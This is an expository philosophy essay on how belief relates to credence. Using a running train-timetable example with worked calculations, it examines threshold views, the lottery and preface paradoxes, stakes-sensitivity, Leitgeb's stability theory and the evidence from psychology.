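Credence-first philosophers who let the threshold for belief move with the stakes face a further problem. Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but she would not bet her life on it to win a penny. If the threshold is whatever credence would make it rational to act on the claim, Stella stops believing it as soon as someone offers her that bet, although she has learned nothing new about steel. On Ross and Schroeder's account, she still believes it, and the danger only overrides her disposition to rely on it.

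Low stakes cause the opposite problem. Most people will never face a choice that depends on whether Salvador Dalí's moustache, when he painted *The Persistence of Memory*, was twice as wide as Cleopatra's nose was long. So any credence in this claim, even zero, is high enough for them to act on, and they would all count as believing it. Weatherson's earlier account avoided this result by also requiring a credence above one-half, but someone who knows that a coin is very slightly biased towards heads could still count as believing it will land heads. A fixed threshold well above one-half avoids all these problems.

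### Evidence from psychology

Stories about Quirin cannot settle how actual minds work. Jonathan Weisberg uses cognitive psychology to address that question in *Belief In Psyontology* (2020), and concludes that people have both categorical and graded beliefs, and that neither is more fundamental. According to Jackson's *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Weisberg draws on research on judgement and decision-making, on cognitive closure (roughly, settling on an answer and no longer looking for others), and on memory and metacognition (people's monitoring of their own thinking). He argues that in each area people treat the same claim as flatly true on some occasions and as merely probable on others, and he thinks having two kinds of belief explains this best.

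Jackson finds a similar pattern in work by Johnson and colleagues. People clearly have probabilistic attitudes, since they say things like "there's a 70% chance of rain". But when they predict what follows from an uncertain claim, they tend to treat the claim as simply true or false.

In one experiment, participants learned about a set of coloured shapes drawn by children. The set included five triangles, three of them by a child called Bob. Nearly all the participants thought that Bob had probably drawn a new triangle too, with about 60% confidence. When asked to predict its colour, they considered only the colours that Bob used and ignored the 40% chance that another child had drawn it.

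To see how much difference this can make, suppose that 80% of Bob's shapes were green but only 20% of the other children's were. (These figures are invented.) Someone who allowed for both possibilities would put the chance of a green triangle at

(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.56

and someone who took it as true that Bob had drawn it would say 0.8.

Two mental states would explain why people can be 60% sure of something and then reason as though it were certain. But a credence-first philosopher can say that the participants only ever had one state, a credence of 0.6, and rounded it up to make the next question easier. The rounding may also have little to do with belief reports, since a participant who has just said "60%" might well object if someone reported that she believes Bob drew the triangle. And people may reason like this only about categories, such as whose drawing something is.

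Jackson also describes preliminary studies by Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo, who told participants that a man named John had strong evidence for a claim, which was religious for some participants and factual for others. Participants tended to say that John "believes" the religious claim and "thinks" the factual one. They were also more likely to describe his attitude as all-or-nothing in the religious case and as a matter of probability in the factual one. Jackson takes this as tentative support for two states. It is weaker support than the drawings because it concerns how people describe John, and she warns that ordinary people's theories of credence may be wrong.

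Two-state theorists also have to explain how the states work together. Renzo treats the fares as certain and the stop as a toss-up within one calculation, and tomorrow he might treat the fares as uncertain too. In *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, Staffel asks how people combine the two states when they reason. One proposal is that they adjust their other credences as though they had learned the claims they are treating as true. But those adjustments could take a lot of work, and outright belief was supposed to make reasoning simpler.

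Two-state theorists also disagree about whether a person can believe something in which she has a low credence. Jackson calls the view that she can "strong dualism", and the view that belief always goes along with high credence "weak dualism". If weak dualism is true, the host can safely infer what Nadia believes from how sure she is, even though these are different facts about her, but he may get it wrong if strong dualism is true.

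### Doing without belief

Kaplan's *Bayesian challenge* is aimed at the view that people need beliefs as well as credences. If Nadia's belief about the train supports the same choices as her credence, she doesn't need the belief. If it supports different ones, she should follow her credence, since it reflects the chance that she is wrong.

Richard Jeffrey wrote in 1970 that Ramsey had "sucked the marrow" out of the notion of belief when he worked out how to measure its degrees. According to Clarke, Jeffrey thought we should replace the obsolete notion of belief with the more useful notion of credence. Clarke keeps belief but treats it as a special case of credence.

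Jeffrey's view would save the host from having to find a threshold. But if there is no outright belief, then neither Nadia nor Tomas believes the train leaves at 23:10, and no one has ever believed anything. Jackson points out that an eliminativist must therefore explain how ordinary talk about the mind could be so mistaken. The eliminativist might say that "she believes it" is a loose way to say that her credence is high, but then his advice on making reports is hard to tell apart from a credence-first philosopher's.

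Ross and Schroeder answer the challenge itself by arguing that trusting your credences is good advice if calculating with them takes no time or effort. Renzo, however, doesn't have enough time to do the calculations. Even Leonard Savage, who built one of the standard versions of decision theory, accepted that anyone who uses it must treat some uncertain consequences as sure. That gives people a good reason to take claims for granted. The drawings left open whether doing so requires a separate state of belief.

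Some philosophers want to do without credence. Richard Holton argues that people cannot form credences, and that our basic state is "simple, all-out belief". But he also thinks people have "partial beliefs", which come in degrees, so he and his opponents may disagree mostly about how much the word "credence" implies.

### Credence as belief about probability

Belief-first philosophers accept both belief and confidence, but treat confidence as a belief about how likely something is. Moon and Jackson propose that to have a certain credence in a claim is to believe that the claim is likely to that degree. If Fred is 0.6 confident that it will rain, he believes that it is 0.6 likely to rain. If he has some confidence but no idea how much, he may believe only that it *might* rain. Jackson doesn't hold this view herself, and in *Belief and Credence* (2019) she defends the view that belief and credence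 are two distinct states. But she agrees with Moon that critics had dismissed the belief-first view too quickly.

One of those critics, David Christensen, asked what kind of probability these beliefs are about. Suppose you are 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated on Friday's test. If the probability is your own credence, then your credence is a belief about itself, which doesn't explain what a credence is. If it is a frequency, you must believe something like "in four-tenths of cases of a certain kind, someone cheated", and you may never have thought about any such cases. Moon and Jackson agree that neither answer works, and say they mean the everyday sort of probability, which changes with what a person has to go on. For example, Fred can say that 567 × 123 is very unlikely to be 69,741 before he works it out, and that it very likely is 69,741 afterwards.

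Keith Frankish objects that dogs and small children can be more or less confident without having any concept of probability. A dog might be pretty confident that it is about to go for a walk. Moon and Jackson think that such creatures may understand something as simple as "might" or "probably". But very simple creatures like honeybees may act in line with the odds without having credences or beliefs about probability.

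Holton has evidence that seems to favour the belief-first side. People do better with a medical problem when they read that "10 out of every 1,000 women" have breast cancer than when they read that the probability is 1%. He argues that if probabilities were degrees of an attitude, the percentage version should be easier, because it gives people exactly the degrees they need. Jackson replies that everyone in this debate accepts that people have beliefs about probability. Such beliefs could be useful in reasoning even if credences are something else.

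Ray Buchanan and Sinan Dogramaci defended a new version of the view in 2026. Schwarz explains in *Are credences beliefs about probability?* that they think a sentence like "The probability that the train leaves at 23:10 is 0.9" can be true relative to one body of evidence and false relative to another. They don't tie the probability to the evidence the person has at the time. "Might" seems to work this way. If Nadia believes the train might be late, she believes roughly that her own information doesn't rule it out, whatever the railway knows.

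Schwarz thinks this still connects credence to evidence in the wrong way. He asks us to imagine an agent who accepts bets on a claim and says she is confident of it, but judges it improbable on her evidence. Nadia would be like this if she bet heavily on 23:10 while admitting that one faint memory of a timetable makes it unlikely. Schwarz believes such an agent can even be rational, but his objection only requires that we can make sense of her. If being confident *meant* believing that the claim is probable on the evidence, we couldn't describe her without contradicting ourselves. Rudolf Carnap thought people's credences should match their evidence, and Ramsey and de Finetti disagreed, but none of them thought the match was part of what "credence" means.

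Moon and Jackson may be able to avoid this problem, because they mention several accounts of everyday probability without committing themselves to any. On one account, a claim is probable for someone if an ideal thinker in her situation would be fairly confident of it. Changing to this account would not help, because Nadia could also admit that an ideal thinker would be less confident than she is.

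Schwarz suggests that Buchanan and Dogramaci could treat the truth of "the probability is 0.9" as relative to an assignment of probabilities rather than to evidence. This avoids the problem with evidence, and he is willing to grant that every credence report then translates into a report of a belief about probability. But he denies that this makes belief the more basic state. Ordinary beliefs represent the world as being one way rather than another, and the belief that the probability is 0.9, understood this way, does not. Perhaps we can understand it only as a credence of 0.9.

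Standard decision theory works out what people should do from their credences and how much they value each outcome. Schwarz also objects that if credences are beliefs about probability, then a person's other beliefs are "idle wheels" that never explain what she does. A belief-first philosopher could borrow an answer from Ross and Schroeder. Renzo uses his plain beliefs about fares and fines to work out what each outcome would cost, and his beliefs about probability to weigh the outcomes. Schwarz would say that this changes the standard theory, but people who use that theory already have to take some outcomes for granted, as Savage saw.

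Schwarz's other complaint is that the numbers only represent how confident someone is, so being confident can't consist in having beliefs about those numbers. He likes Miriam Khodadadeh Bowen's suggestion, in a 2026 defence of what she calls "comparativism", that the basic fact is people's being *more confident* of some things than of others. If someone's comparisons fit together in the right way, exactly one assignment of probabilities represents them. Suppose Nadia thinks ten raffle tickets are equally likely to win and that one of them must. If she is exactly as confident of 23:10 as she is that ticket 7 will lose, her credence is 0.9. Schwarz thinks we still have to explain what "more confident" means, probably by looking at how people are disposed to act.

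Moon and Jackson could accept many of these comparisons. They could say that Nadia believes 23:10 is *likelier* than 22:50, without assigning a probability to either. They would still disagree with Bowen about which is more basic, the comparative confidence or the belief about what is likelier. Bowen's account leaves open what a plain belief report means. One could add that Nadia believes a claim when she is more confident of it than of some benchmark, such as drawing a white ball from a bag of mostly white balls, but someone would then have to choose the benchmark.

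### What to measure

The host's task depends on which of these views he accepts. If he needs Nadia's credence, Jackson recommends asking how "confident" she is, since few people know the word "credence". Jackson also recommends letting her answer in words if a number would be too exact. The host could check her answer by offering her bets, but bets can mislead as well. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagine a Zen monk who is sure which mountain he is looking at but won't bet on it, because he doesn't care about any outcome. Other behavior can also mislead. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off their desk.

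If he needs to know what Nadia treats as true, he should find out how she plans. She might stay for dessert because she takes it for granted that the train leaves at 23:10, or because she has decided the risk is worth it. If she also asks the other guests for a taxi number in case the train has gone, she is probably treating the 23:10 departure as likely rather than as true.

| View | What makes "She believes it leaves at 23:10" true | What the reporter must find out |
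|---|---|---|
| Belief is a kind of credence | Her credence in 23:10 reaches the threshold. | How confident she is, and where the threshold is. If the threshold moves with the stakes, he must also find out what she stands to lose. |
| Credence is a kind of belief | She believes that the train leaves at 23:10, which is a different belief from the belief that it *probably* does. | Which of these claims she accepts. He can ask whether she would drop "probably" from her answer. |
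| Belief and credence are separate | On Ross and Schroeder's account, she is disposed to treat 23:10 as true in her reasoning, unless the danger of being wrong overrides this. | Whether she leaves other times out of her plans when little is at stake. Her confidence is only indirect evidence. |
| There is no outright belief | Nothing does, strictly speaking. | How confident she is, so that he can report that instead. |

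## Setting a threshold on confidence

Nadia is nine-tenths sure that the last train leaves at 23:10. If believing a claim is just having a high enough credence in it, her host only needs to know how high is high enough. Write Cr(*p*) for a person's credence in a claim *p*, and *t* for the threshold, which is some number above one-half and no higher than 1. The threshold view is then:

she believes *p* if and only if Cr(*p*) ≥ *t*

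In 1992 the philosopher Richard Foley discussed a companion principle about what it is rational to believe. He called it the *Lockean thesis*, after some remarks of John Locke's:

it is rational for her to believe *p* if and only if it is rational for her to have Cr(*p*) ≥ *t*

Some philosophers use Foley's name, "the Lockean thesis", for both a descriptive form (the threshold view) and a normative form. Jackson warns against mixing them up. Suppose *t* is 0.85 and Nadia has a credence of 0.9 that the train leaves at 23:10. On the descriptive form, it follows that she believes this. On the normative form, she may not believe it, though she would then be irrational. Someone who thinks that belief and credence are separate states can accept the normative form but not the descriptive one. He could infer from Nadia's credence only that she *should* believe that the train leaves at 23:10, and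 he would have to assume that she is rational before reporting that she does.

### Why not 0.849?

If the threshold is 0.85, a person with a credence of 0.850 believes the claim and a person with a credence of 0.849 does not. Yet the two would behave almost identically. Both would pay 84p for a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true, and they would disagree only about prices between 84.9p and 85p. That difference seems too small to make one of them a believer and the other not. Any threshold a philosopher picks for belief looks arbitrary, unlike the threshold for being a millionaire.

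Keefe (2024), in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness*, replies that "believes" is vague, as "tall" and "bald" are. No exact height separates tall people from the rest, and some people are borderline cases. Similarly, a credence of 0.97 may clearly be high enough for belief and a credence of 0.3 clearly too low, while for some credences in between neither answer is quite right. Her opponents can say that the same problem arises for the borderline range, because nothing explains why it should run from 0.8 to 0.9 rather than from 0.7 to 0.8. Keefe answers that vagueness is everywhere in language, and that people don't conclude from it that nobody is tall.

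Her answer seems good enough. The borderline cases of "tall" fall where they do only because of how people use the word, and the same could be true of "believes". Arbitrariness is a problem only for those who expect the threshold to mark a deep division in the mind. But vagueness doesn't solve the harder problems for the threshold, which arise wherever it is set below 1.

### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

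Suppose the threshold is 0.99, and Nadia knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, which is above the threshold, so she believes that it will lose. The same is true of every other ticket, so she has 1,000 such beliefs. She also believes that one of the tickets will win, because her credence in that is 1. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

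So far, Nadia does not believe any single claim that contradicts itself. For her to do so, we need a further principle, *closure under conjunction*: if it is rational to believe *p* and rational to believe *q*, then it is rational to believe that *p* and *q* are both true. By applying this principle repeatedly, Nadia could combine her beliefs about the separate tickets into the belief that every ticket will lose, a claim in which her credence is 0.

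According to *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, a threshold below 1 has two separate drawbacks. The beliefs it yields may be inconsistent with one another, and they are not closed under conjunction. If Nadia rejects closure, she need not believe that every ticket will lose, but her other 1,001 beliefs are still inconsistent.

Raising the threshold *t* only increases the number of tickets needed to recreate the problem, which returns once the lottery has at least 1/(1 − *t*) tickets. With a threshold of 0.9999, that is 10,000 tickets.

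Many philosophers therefore say that Nadia should not believe that a given ticket will lose, however many tickets there are. Williamson said something similar about Lottie, who had no belief about her ticket despite a credence of 0.9999. If they are right, a high credence is not enough for rational belief, and they need to explain what Nadia's view about the ticket lacks. The missing element can't be confidence, since she is surer that the ticket will lose than she is about the train.

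### A book with 100 claims

One can avoid the lottery paradox by denying that Nadia should have the beliefs, but that response is less attractive in the *preface paradox*. In Keefe's version, Annie has carefully researched her book and believes every statement in it. She knows that authors make mistakes, so she writes in the preface that at least one of her statements is probably false. Annie seems modest and sensible, and few people would want to deny that she believes what she wrote.

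Suppose that the book contains 100 independent claims and that Annie's credence in each is 0.99. Her credence that they are all true should be

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and her credence that the book contains a mistake should be about 0.63. With a threshold of 0.99, Annie believes each claim but does not believe their conjunction, so her beliefs break the closure principle. She doesn't yet believe that there *is* a mistake, because 0.63 is also too low. In a book of 459 such claims, though, her credence in a mistake would pass 0.99. She would then believe every claim in her book and also believe that one of them is false.

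Jackson separates two halves of the Lockean thesis because the paradoxes threaten different halves. The first is that people should believe a claim *only if* their credence in it is high. If closure is true, Annie is a counterexample, since she should believe the conjunction of her 100 claims even though her credence in it is only 0.37. The lottery threatens the second half, which is that people should believe a claim *if* their credence in it is high.

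One could try to solve the preface paradox by keeping only the second half of the threshold rule, that Annie should believe whatever she is confident enough of. She may then believe that her whole book is right even though she thinks it's more likely wrong. This is odd, and the solution fails for the longer book. With 459 claims, her credence in a mistake is high enough that she should believe there is one, but by closure she should also believe there is none.

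### What a threshold does guarantee

Both paradoxes need a lot of beliefs. With a threshold of 0.99, any 99 of a person's beliefs can all be true together, provided her credences obey the probability rules. For each belief, her credence that it is false is at most 0.01. Her credence that at least one of the 99 is false can't be more than the sum of these:

99 × 0.01 = 0.99

That leaves her a credence of at least 0.01 that all 99 beliefs are true, which she could not have if they contradicted one another. The calculation does not require the beliefs to be independent. With 100 beliefs, the probabilities of error can add up to 1, so consistency is no longer guaranteed. For example, if one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery is certain to win, the 100 beliefs that each particular ticket will lose cannot all be true.

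Lower thresholds guarantee consistency among fewer beliefs. At 0.85, any six beliefs are sure to be consistent, but seven may not be, because seven doubts of 0.15 add up to more than 1. At every threshold above one-half, any two beliefs are sure to be consistent, so nobody with coherent credences believes both a claim and its negation.

A threshold also preserves belief when someone reasons from a single premise. If the last train leaves at 23:10, then some train leaves after 23:00. Nadia must be at least as confident of the second claim as of the first, because it is true whenever the first is. So if her credence in the first reaches the threshold, her credence in the second does too. When she reasons from several premises, her doubts can add up, but her doubt about the conclusion can't exceed their sum. If her credence in each of three premises is at least 0.99, her credence in a conclusion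 that follows from them is at least 0.97.

### A stolen phone

Some trouble for the threshold involves only one belief. In an example from Buchak, in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, you leave a seminar room to get a drink, and when you come back someone has stolen your phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room. You barely know them and have no evidence about which of them took it, except that (let us say) men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake took it should then be

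10/11 ≈ 0.91

A threshold of 0.9 implies that you should believe Jake stole your phone. Buchak and many others think you should not, because you have no evidence about Jake in particular.

Raising the threshold to 0.99 would solve the problem in this case, but the problem returns with a more extreme statistic. If men were a thousand times more likely to steal phones, your credence would be 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999, and your only evidence against Jake would still be that he is a man.

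Now suppose you have no such statistic. You think Jake and Barbara are equally likely to have taken the phone until a passer-by, who is right about such things 85% of the time, tells you she saw Jake take it. Your credence that he did should then be 0.85. Many people would think it reasonable to believe her. If so, belief is reasonable at 0.85 in this case and unreasonable at 0.91 in the other, so no single threshold fits both. Buchak concludes that there is no formal way to reduce a rational person's beliefs to her credences.

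Jackson reports that Buchak also links belief to praise and blame, which on her view depend on what we believe and not on high credence alone. Courts seem to agree, since they would probably not convict Jake on the statistic. But the Lockean could reply that it may be fine to believe Jake did it and wrong only to blame him on such evidence. *Statistical Resentment* treats resentment as special because norms for belief and norms for action both apply to it, and resentment is more than a belief. Our reluctance to blame him might come from the unfairness of holding him to account for what other men do.

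That explanation is plausible in Jake's case, but it cannot cover every case. Believing that a lottery ticket will lose is unfair to no one, yet many people hesitate to believe it. A Lockean could reply that they do believe it and are only reluctant to say so without "probably". Philosophers who share Buchak's reaction to the phone case will find this hard to accept, because they would sincerely answer "I don't know who took it" while offering ten to one on Jake.

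### Giving up closure

Keefe, following Foley and others, responds to the paradoxes by giving up closure under conjunction. She thinks Annie has good reasons to believe each of her claims and also to believe that one of them is wrong, so rational people can have inconsistent beliefs. Keefe compares drawing a conclusion from many beliefs to moving down a row of people, each very slightly shorter than the last. A few steps from a tall person will bring you to another tall person, but many steps may not.

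Critics object that we constantly reason from several beliefs at once, and that logic would be of little use if we couldn't trust the results. The limit on how doubts add up partly answers this objection. Confidence in a conclusion from three premises, each held at 0.99, can't fall below 0.97, so Annie can safely use three of her claims in an argument, and she can see why she shouldn't use all 100.

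With a sharp threshold, though, closure can fail with only two beliefs. If Nadia has a credence of exactly 0.99 in each of two independent claims, her credence in their conjunction is 0.9801. She could then believe that Owen is coming to dinner and believe that Priya is coming, but not believe that both are coming. It would be very strange for her to say the first two things and refuse to say the third. A vague boundary helps here. If no sharp line separates 0.99 from 0.98, we needn't say that Nadia's belief stops between them, and closure clearly fails only for long lists. Without closure, however, someone who has checked two of Nadia's beliefs separately can't assume that she believes their conjunction, particularly if her credence in each was near the borderline.

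This repair does nothing about the phone. Your belief about Jake is a single belief, so there is nothing to conjoin.

### Credence 1 in a context

Roger Clarke, Daniel Greco and Dylan Dodd keep closure by setting the threshold at 1. If a person's credence in each of two claims is 1, her credence that both are true must also be 1, so her beliefs are consistent and closed under conjunction. She does not believe that a lottery ticket will lose, however big the lottery, because she gives it some chance of winning. Greco likes the view's simplicity, and Clarke thinks the threshold is not arbitrary, because there is a "qualitative difference" between having no doubt and having some.

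Requiring a credence of 1 for belief is a problem because people are hardly ever completely certain. Keefe would say that London is in England and that Bern is in Switzerland, but she is a little surer about London, so she can't have a credence of 1 in both. Under this requirement, she may believe neither, and most of what people say about one another's beliefs would be false.

Dodd supports the view with an argument about representation. A map of Europe that puts Amsterdam in the right place does not leave open the possibility that Amsterdam lies west of Paris. Dodd thinks beliefs represent the world in the same way, so believing a claim does not leave open the possibility that it is false, whereas having a credence below 1 does. Keefe replies that he confuses what a representation shows with how confident someone is that it is accurate. She could draw a map to explore a guess about where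 some places are, and it would show only one arrangement even though she wasn't sure that arrangement was correct.

Clarke tries to avoid the loss of nearly all our beliefs by letting credence vary with context. On his account, a person's credence in a context depends only on the possibilities that she takes seriously there. Suppose that Nadia's credences over *all* the possibilities are 0.90 for a last train at 23:10, 0.08 for one at 22:50, and 0.02 for no late trains at all. At the start of dinner she ignores everything except 23:10. Roughly speaking, her credence in that context is

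0.90 / 0.90 = 1

and she believes that the train leaves at 23:10. When another guest says he thought it was 22:50, she starts to take that seriously, and her credence becomes

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.08) ≈ 0.92

so she no longer believes it.

Clarke needs the wider set of credences, which he calls *global*, to explain how people change their minds. The standard rule for learning, *conditionalisation*, is that on learning *q*, a person's new credence in *p* should equal her old credence in *p* given *q*:

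Cr(*p* given *q*) = Cr(*p* and *q*) / Cr(*q*)

If Nadia's credence in *p* is already 1, the top and bottom of this fraction are equal. So her credence in *p* stays at 1 when she learns anything she had given some chance of being true. Without global credences, then, no rational person could lose a belief by getting new evidence. Global credences let Nadia have a credence of 1 in her local context and a lower one when the context widens.

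This version gives plausible results in all the problem cases. While Annie is writing her twelfth claim, she may ignore the chance that it is false and so believe it. When she turns to the preface, she takes seriously the possibility that she has made mistakes and stops believing some of the claims, so she never has all the inconsistent beliefs at once. You don't believe that Jake took your phone, because you take seriously the possibility that Barbara did. But you could believe it on the word of the passer-by if you ignored the chance that the passer-by is mistaken.

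Keefe argues that the account does not fit how people's confidence behaves. Annie is confident of her twelfth claim because she has thought hard about how it might be false and has found arguments, though not conclusive ones, against each possibility. Ignoring those possibilities would have been irresponsible. Taking more possibilities of error seriously can therefore raise a person's confidence, and she can believe something while keeping them in mind. Keefe also imagines an optimist and a pessimist who take account of the same possibilities, including an unlikely disaster, but have different attitudes. The pessimist dwells on the disaster, while the optimist refuses to be bothered by it.

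It is also unclear which possibilities count as the ones a person takes seriously. They can't be only those she is consciously thinking about, because she is thinking about very few at any moment. If they include whatever she would consider when prompted, almost every possibility counts. Any standard between these two is a matter of degree, so Clarke's threshold would be as vague as the ones it was meant to replace.

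A further problem is that someone with a credence of 1 that Strasbourg is in France should, it seems, bet everything she owns on it to win £1. Clarke says that being offered the bet would change the context and lower her credence. Keefe answers that the person doesn't regard the bet as fair even before anyone offers it, and that this is already a fact about her confidence.

Keefe also finds a tension in Clarke's motives. Clarke argues that believing something involves having made up your mind, whereas a person with a credence below 1 may go on looking for evidence. But if a chance remark can widen the context, someone Clarke counts as having made up their mind may not stay that way for long. Nadia, for example, would have her mind made up about the train only until another guest happened to mention 22:50.

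Together these criticisms are strong, but they count mostly against treating credence 1 as a measure of confidence. Clarke could drop the claim that Nadia is *maximally* confident at the start of dinner and say only that she leaves other departure times out of her reasoning. He would then be close to philosophers who treat belief as a state separate from confidence.

### Thresholds that move with the stakes

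Another way to avoid an arbitrary number is to work out the threshold from the choices a person faces. Suppose that relying on a claim will gain her *G* if it is true and cost her *L* if it is false, compared with playing safe. On average she does at least as well by relying on it when

Cr(*p*) × *G* ≥ (1 − Cr(*p*)) × *L*

which is the same as

Cr(*p*) ≥ *L* / (*G* + *L*)

On the simplest view of this kind, the right-hand side is the threshold for belief. The lift was worth 9 to Nadia, and staying was worth 10 with the train and 0 without it, so staying gains her 1 or costs her 9, and the threshold is 0.9. Here are two other evenings (the values are invented):

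| What happens if the train has gone | *G* | *L* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| She takes a taxi, which makes the evening worth 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| She is stranded, and the evening is worth 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.90 |
| She misses an operation, and the evening is worth −90 | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

Nadia's credence that the train leaves at 23:10 is 0.9 on all three evenings, but she believes it on the first, only just believes it on the second, and does not believe it on the third. This matches how people behave in cases like Keefe's, where someone readily says that the bank is open on Saturday but holds back from saying so when her friend's life depends on it, although she has no new evidence and is no less confident.

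However, the person with the bank may still hold her belief and only be unwilling to *rely* on it or vouch for it to her friend. That explanation avoids the odd results about Stella's steel and Dalí's moustache. The moving threshold also has trouble when one claim matters to two choices at once. If Nadia is deciding whether to have coffee and whether she can promise to be at the hospital, each choice sets a different threshold for her single credence about the 23:10 train.

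It is also unclear whose stakes should count. In the bank example, the same person holds the belief and reports it. But suppose the host tells the babysitter, who has an exam in the morning, that Nadia believes the train leaves at 23:10. If the threshold depends on Nadia's stakes, the exam is irrelevant. If it depends on the stakes in the conversation, "she believes it" could be true when the host says it to the guests but false when the host repeats it to the babysitter.

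Moving the threshold does not solve the lottery paradox. As long as *G* is more than zero and *L* is finite, the threshold is below 1, and in a big enough lottery, confidence that any given ticket will lose reaches it. When little is at stake, the lottery can be tiny. At a threshold of 0.75, four tickets are enough.

Letting the threshold vary with the stakes does not explain the phone case any better. Accusing an innocent man is a serious wrong, so the threshold for believing that Jake did it could be 0.99, well above your credence of 0.91. But then the passer-by's word, which gives you a credence of only 0.85, should not be enough either. And if you don't intend to accuse anyone, the threshold drops and you should believe that Jake is the thief.

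### Stability

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory keeps closure without requiring certainty. Leitgeb asks for more than a high credence: the credence must also stay high whatever the person might learn, so long as it is compatible with the claim. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability* gives the definition. For a number *r* of at least one-half, a claim *X* is *stable* if

Cr(*X* given *Y*) > *r*

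for every claim *Y* that is compatible with *X* and has a credence above 0. In this theory a rational person has one strongest belief, which is stable, and she believes whatever follows from it and nothing else.

Suppose Nadia's host finds a scarf after dinner. His credence that it is Owen's is 0.60, Priya's 0.25, Ruth's 0.10 and Sam's 0.05. Let *r* be one-half. The test for a claim uses the information that would lower his credence in it the most without ruling it out.

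| Claim about the scarf | Credence | Most damaging information | Credence after learning it | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen's | 0.60 | None lowers it | 0.60 | Yes |
| Owen's or Ruth's | 0.70 | It isn't Owen's | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 | No |
| Owen's or Priya's | 0.85 | It isn't Owen's | 0.25 / 0.40 ≈ 0.63 | Yes |
| Owen's, Priya's or Sam's | 0.90 | It isn't Owen's or Priya's | 0.05 / 0.15 ≈ 0.33 | No |
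| Owen's, Priya's or Ruth's | 0.95 | It isn't Owen's or Priya's | 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67 | Yes |

A bold host could take "it's Owen's" as his strongest belief, while a more cautious one could take "it's Owen's or Priya's". The cautious host then believes exactly the claims in which his credence is at least 0.85, so he obeys the Lockean thesis and closure together. (He believes that the scarf is Owen's, Priya's or Sam's, although that claim is not stable in itself, because it follows from his strongest belief.)

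An ordinary threshold of 0.90 would not have worked, because he would have believed that the scarf is Owen's, Priya's or Ruth's, and also that it is Owen's, Priya's or Sam's, but not that it is Owen's or Priya's. That follows from the other two claims, but his credence in it is only 0.85. In Clarke and Staffel's exchange, Clarke says Leitgeb's main formal result is that, given some assumptions about the thresholds, the claims in which a person has a stably high credence are always consistent and closed under logical consequence.

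The drawback is that nobody can choose the threshold before looking at the person's other credences. A threshold of 0.80 would also have worked for the scarf, but it fails if 0.05 of the host's credence moves from Priya to Ruth. His credence is then 0.80 that the scarf is Owen's or Priya's, and 0.80 that it is Owen's, Ruth's or Sam's. Both claims meet the threshold, but together they imply that the scarf is Owen's, which he thinks only 0.60 likely. So he needs a new threshold, although his confidence that the scarf is Owen's hasn't changed.

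Mierzewski (2018) describes Leitgeb's rule as a formal solution to the lottery paradox. In the 1,000-ticket lottery, let the possibilities be the 1,000 tickets that might win, each with a credence of 0.001. Nadia holds ticket 1. Could she believe that it will lose? Suppose she learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. That is compatible with ticket 1's losing, but it brings her credence in its losing down from 0.999 to

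0.001 / 0.002 = 0.5

which is not above one-half. The same thing happens with any claim that rules out even one ticket, so Nadia believes only that some ticket will win.

But Nadia may never think about the other 999 tickets. If she asks only whether hers will win, there are two possibilities, with credences of 0.001 and 0.999. Nothing compatible with her ticket losing can then lower her credence that it will lose, so that claim is stable and she can believe it. Her credence that it will lose is 0.999 in both cases, but what she believes depends on how she divides up the possibilities.

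Defenders of the theory can accept this, since people often do believe different things when they have different questions in mind. It leads to some strange results, though. Nadia's credence of 0.9 in the 23:10 train is stable if the only other possibility is that the train doesn't leave then. Now suppose that she starts to wonder which platform it leaves from. The station has ten, all equally likely, which gives each combination of 23:10 and a platform a credence of 0.09. If she learned that *either* the train leaves at 23:10 from platform 4 *or* it doesn't leave at 23:10, her credence in 23:10 would fall to

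0.09 / (0.09 + 0.10) ≈ 0.47

so her belief is no longer stable. Merely wondering about the platform would cost Nadia her belief about the time, though she has no more reason to doubt it than before.

Requiring stability also gives the wrong result for the stolen phone. If the only possibilities are Jake and Barbara, your credence of 0.91 in Jake's guilt is stable, so you can believe that he did it. A defender could add other possibilities, such as the phone turning up in Barbara's bag. This is compatible with Jake's guilt, since he might have hidden it there, but learning it would make you think that Barbara was the thief. Your credence is then unstable, as Buchak would want. But adding the possibility that the passer-by has a grudge against Jake makes your credence based on her testimony unstable too. To separate the two cases, the defender needs a reason to include the first possibility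 and leave out the second, and the stability requirement doesn't provide one.

Clarke and Leitgeb both save closure by making belief depend on the possibilities a person has in view. A host who accepted either account could not report that Nadia believes the train leaves at 23:10 without also saying what she was considering at the time, and the report might soon be out of date. If he gives up closure instead, he can leave the report as it is, and he loses only the right to combine many such reports into one. That seems a smaller loss, at least for someone whose job is to describe another person and not to build a logic of belief. He would still have no answer to Buchak, because anyone who thinks that you don't believe Jake took the phone, at a credence of 0.91 or even 0.999, must be judging by something other than your confidence.

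## Checking the threshold against ordinary speech

Setting the threshold for belief at 0.9 or 0.99 assumes that people must be fairly sure of a claim to believe it. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre deny this in *Belief is weak* (2016). They argue that "believes" in everyday English stands for an undemanding state, and that someone who merely thinks a claim likely may be entitled to believe it. If they are right, Nadia's 0.9 is not a borderline case. Her host could truly say that she believes the last train leaves at 23:10 even if she were far less sure of it.

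### "I believe it, but I'm not sure"

It sounds wrong to say "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining," but fine to say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining." Hawthorne and colleagues conclude that people need less evidence to believe something than to assert it. They think lotteries show the same thing, since it seems reasonable to believe that your ticket will lose but not to assert it.

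Jason Stanley had already suggested another explanation. Speakers use "I believe" in such sentences to signal that they have only weak reasons for what follows, much as they use "probably", and not to report a belief. In Clarke and Staffel's exchange, Clarke notes that people hedge less as their credence rises, moving from "maybe" to "probably", then to a plain assertion and finally to "definitely". If Stanley is right, "I believe" belongs somewhere below the plain assertion.

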